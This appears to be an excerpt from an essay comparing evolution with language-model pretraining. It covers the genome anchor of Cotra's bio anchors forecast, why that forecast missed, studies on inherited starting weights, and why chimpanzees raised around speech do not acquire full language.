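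The genome anchor shows that a small inheritance can still take a great deal of computation to produce. It treats the genome's 750 million bytes as the parameters that evolution trained, which is fewer than many language models that run on a phone have. But it takes years to find out whether a change to a genome is good or bad, because the animal has to grow up first, so each data point requires years of brain activity. The total is 10³³ operations, equal to a billion brains running for 32 years each, which would make evolution an enormous training run despite the genome's small size in bytes.

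Cotra's forecast has not held up, but its failure doesn't help us choose between the anchors. Her median date was around 2050, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) considers no longer plausible. She mainly misjudged how fast better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for training. The highest and lowest anchors largely cancelled out, and using only the anchor for a brain-sized network that plans over hours or days would have given almost the same date.

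Of the ways to compare evolution with pretraining, the effect on later learning bears most directly on why people need so few words to learn language. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can raise a child without what evolution supplied. In experiments with artificial networks, inherited starting weights cut training by a factor of about 11 in a study by Midler and Vazquez and about 20 in one by Shuvaev and colleagues. These savings come from very simple tasks, and they are thousands of times too small to explain the gap in words between people and language models.

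Other apes are a more relevant comparison. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, surrounded by speech, come to understand some words but never acquire a full language. Hearing more words would probably not have helped them. By the earlier estimate, about half a megabyte of the functional DNA that changed in our ancestors after the split from chimpanzees concerns the brain. An inheritance far too small to hold a pretrained network can therefore determine whether 200 million words are enough to learn a language. It may do so largely by building a bigger cortex, which would require no stored knowledge of language.
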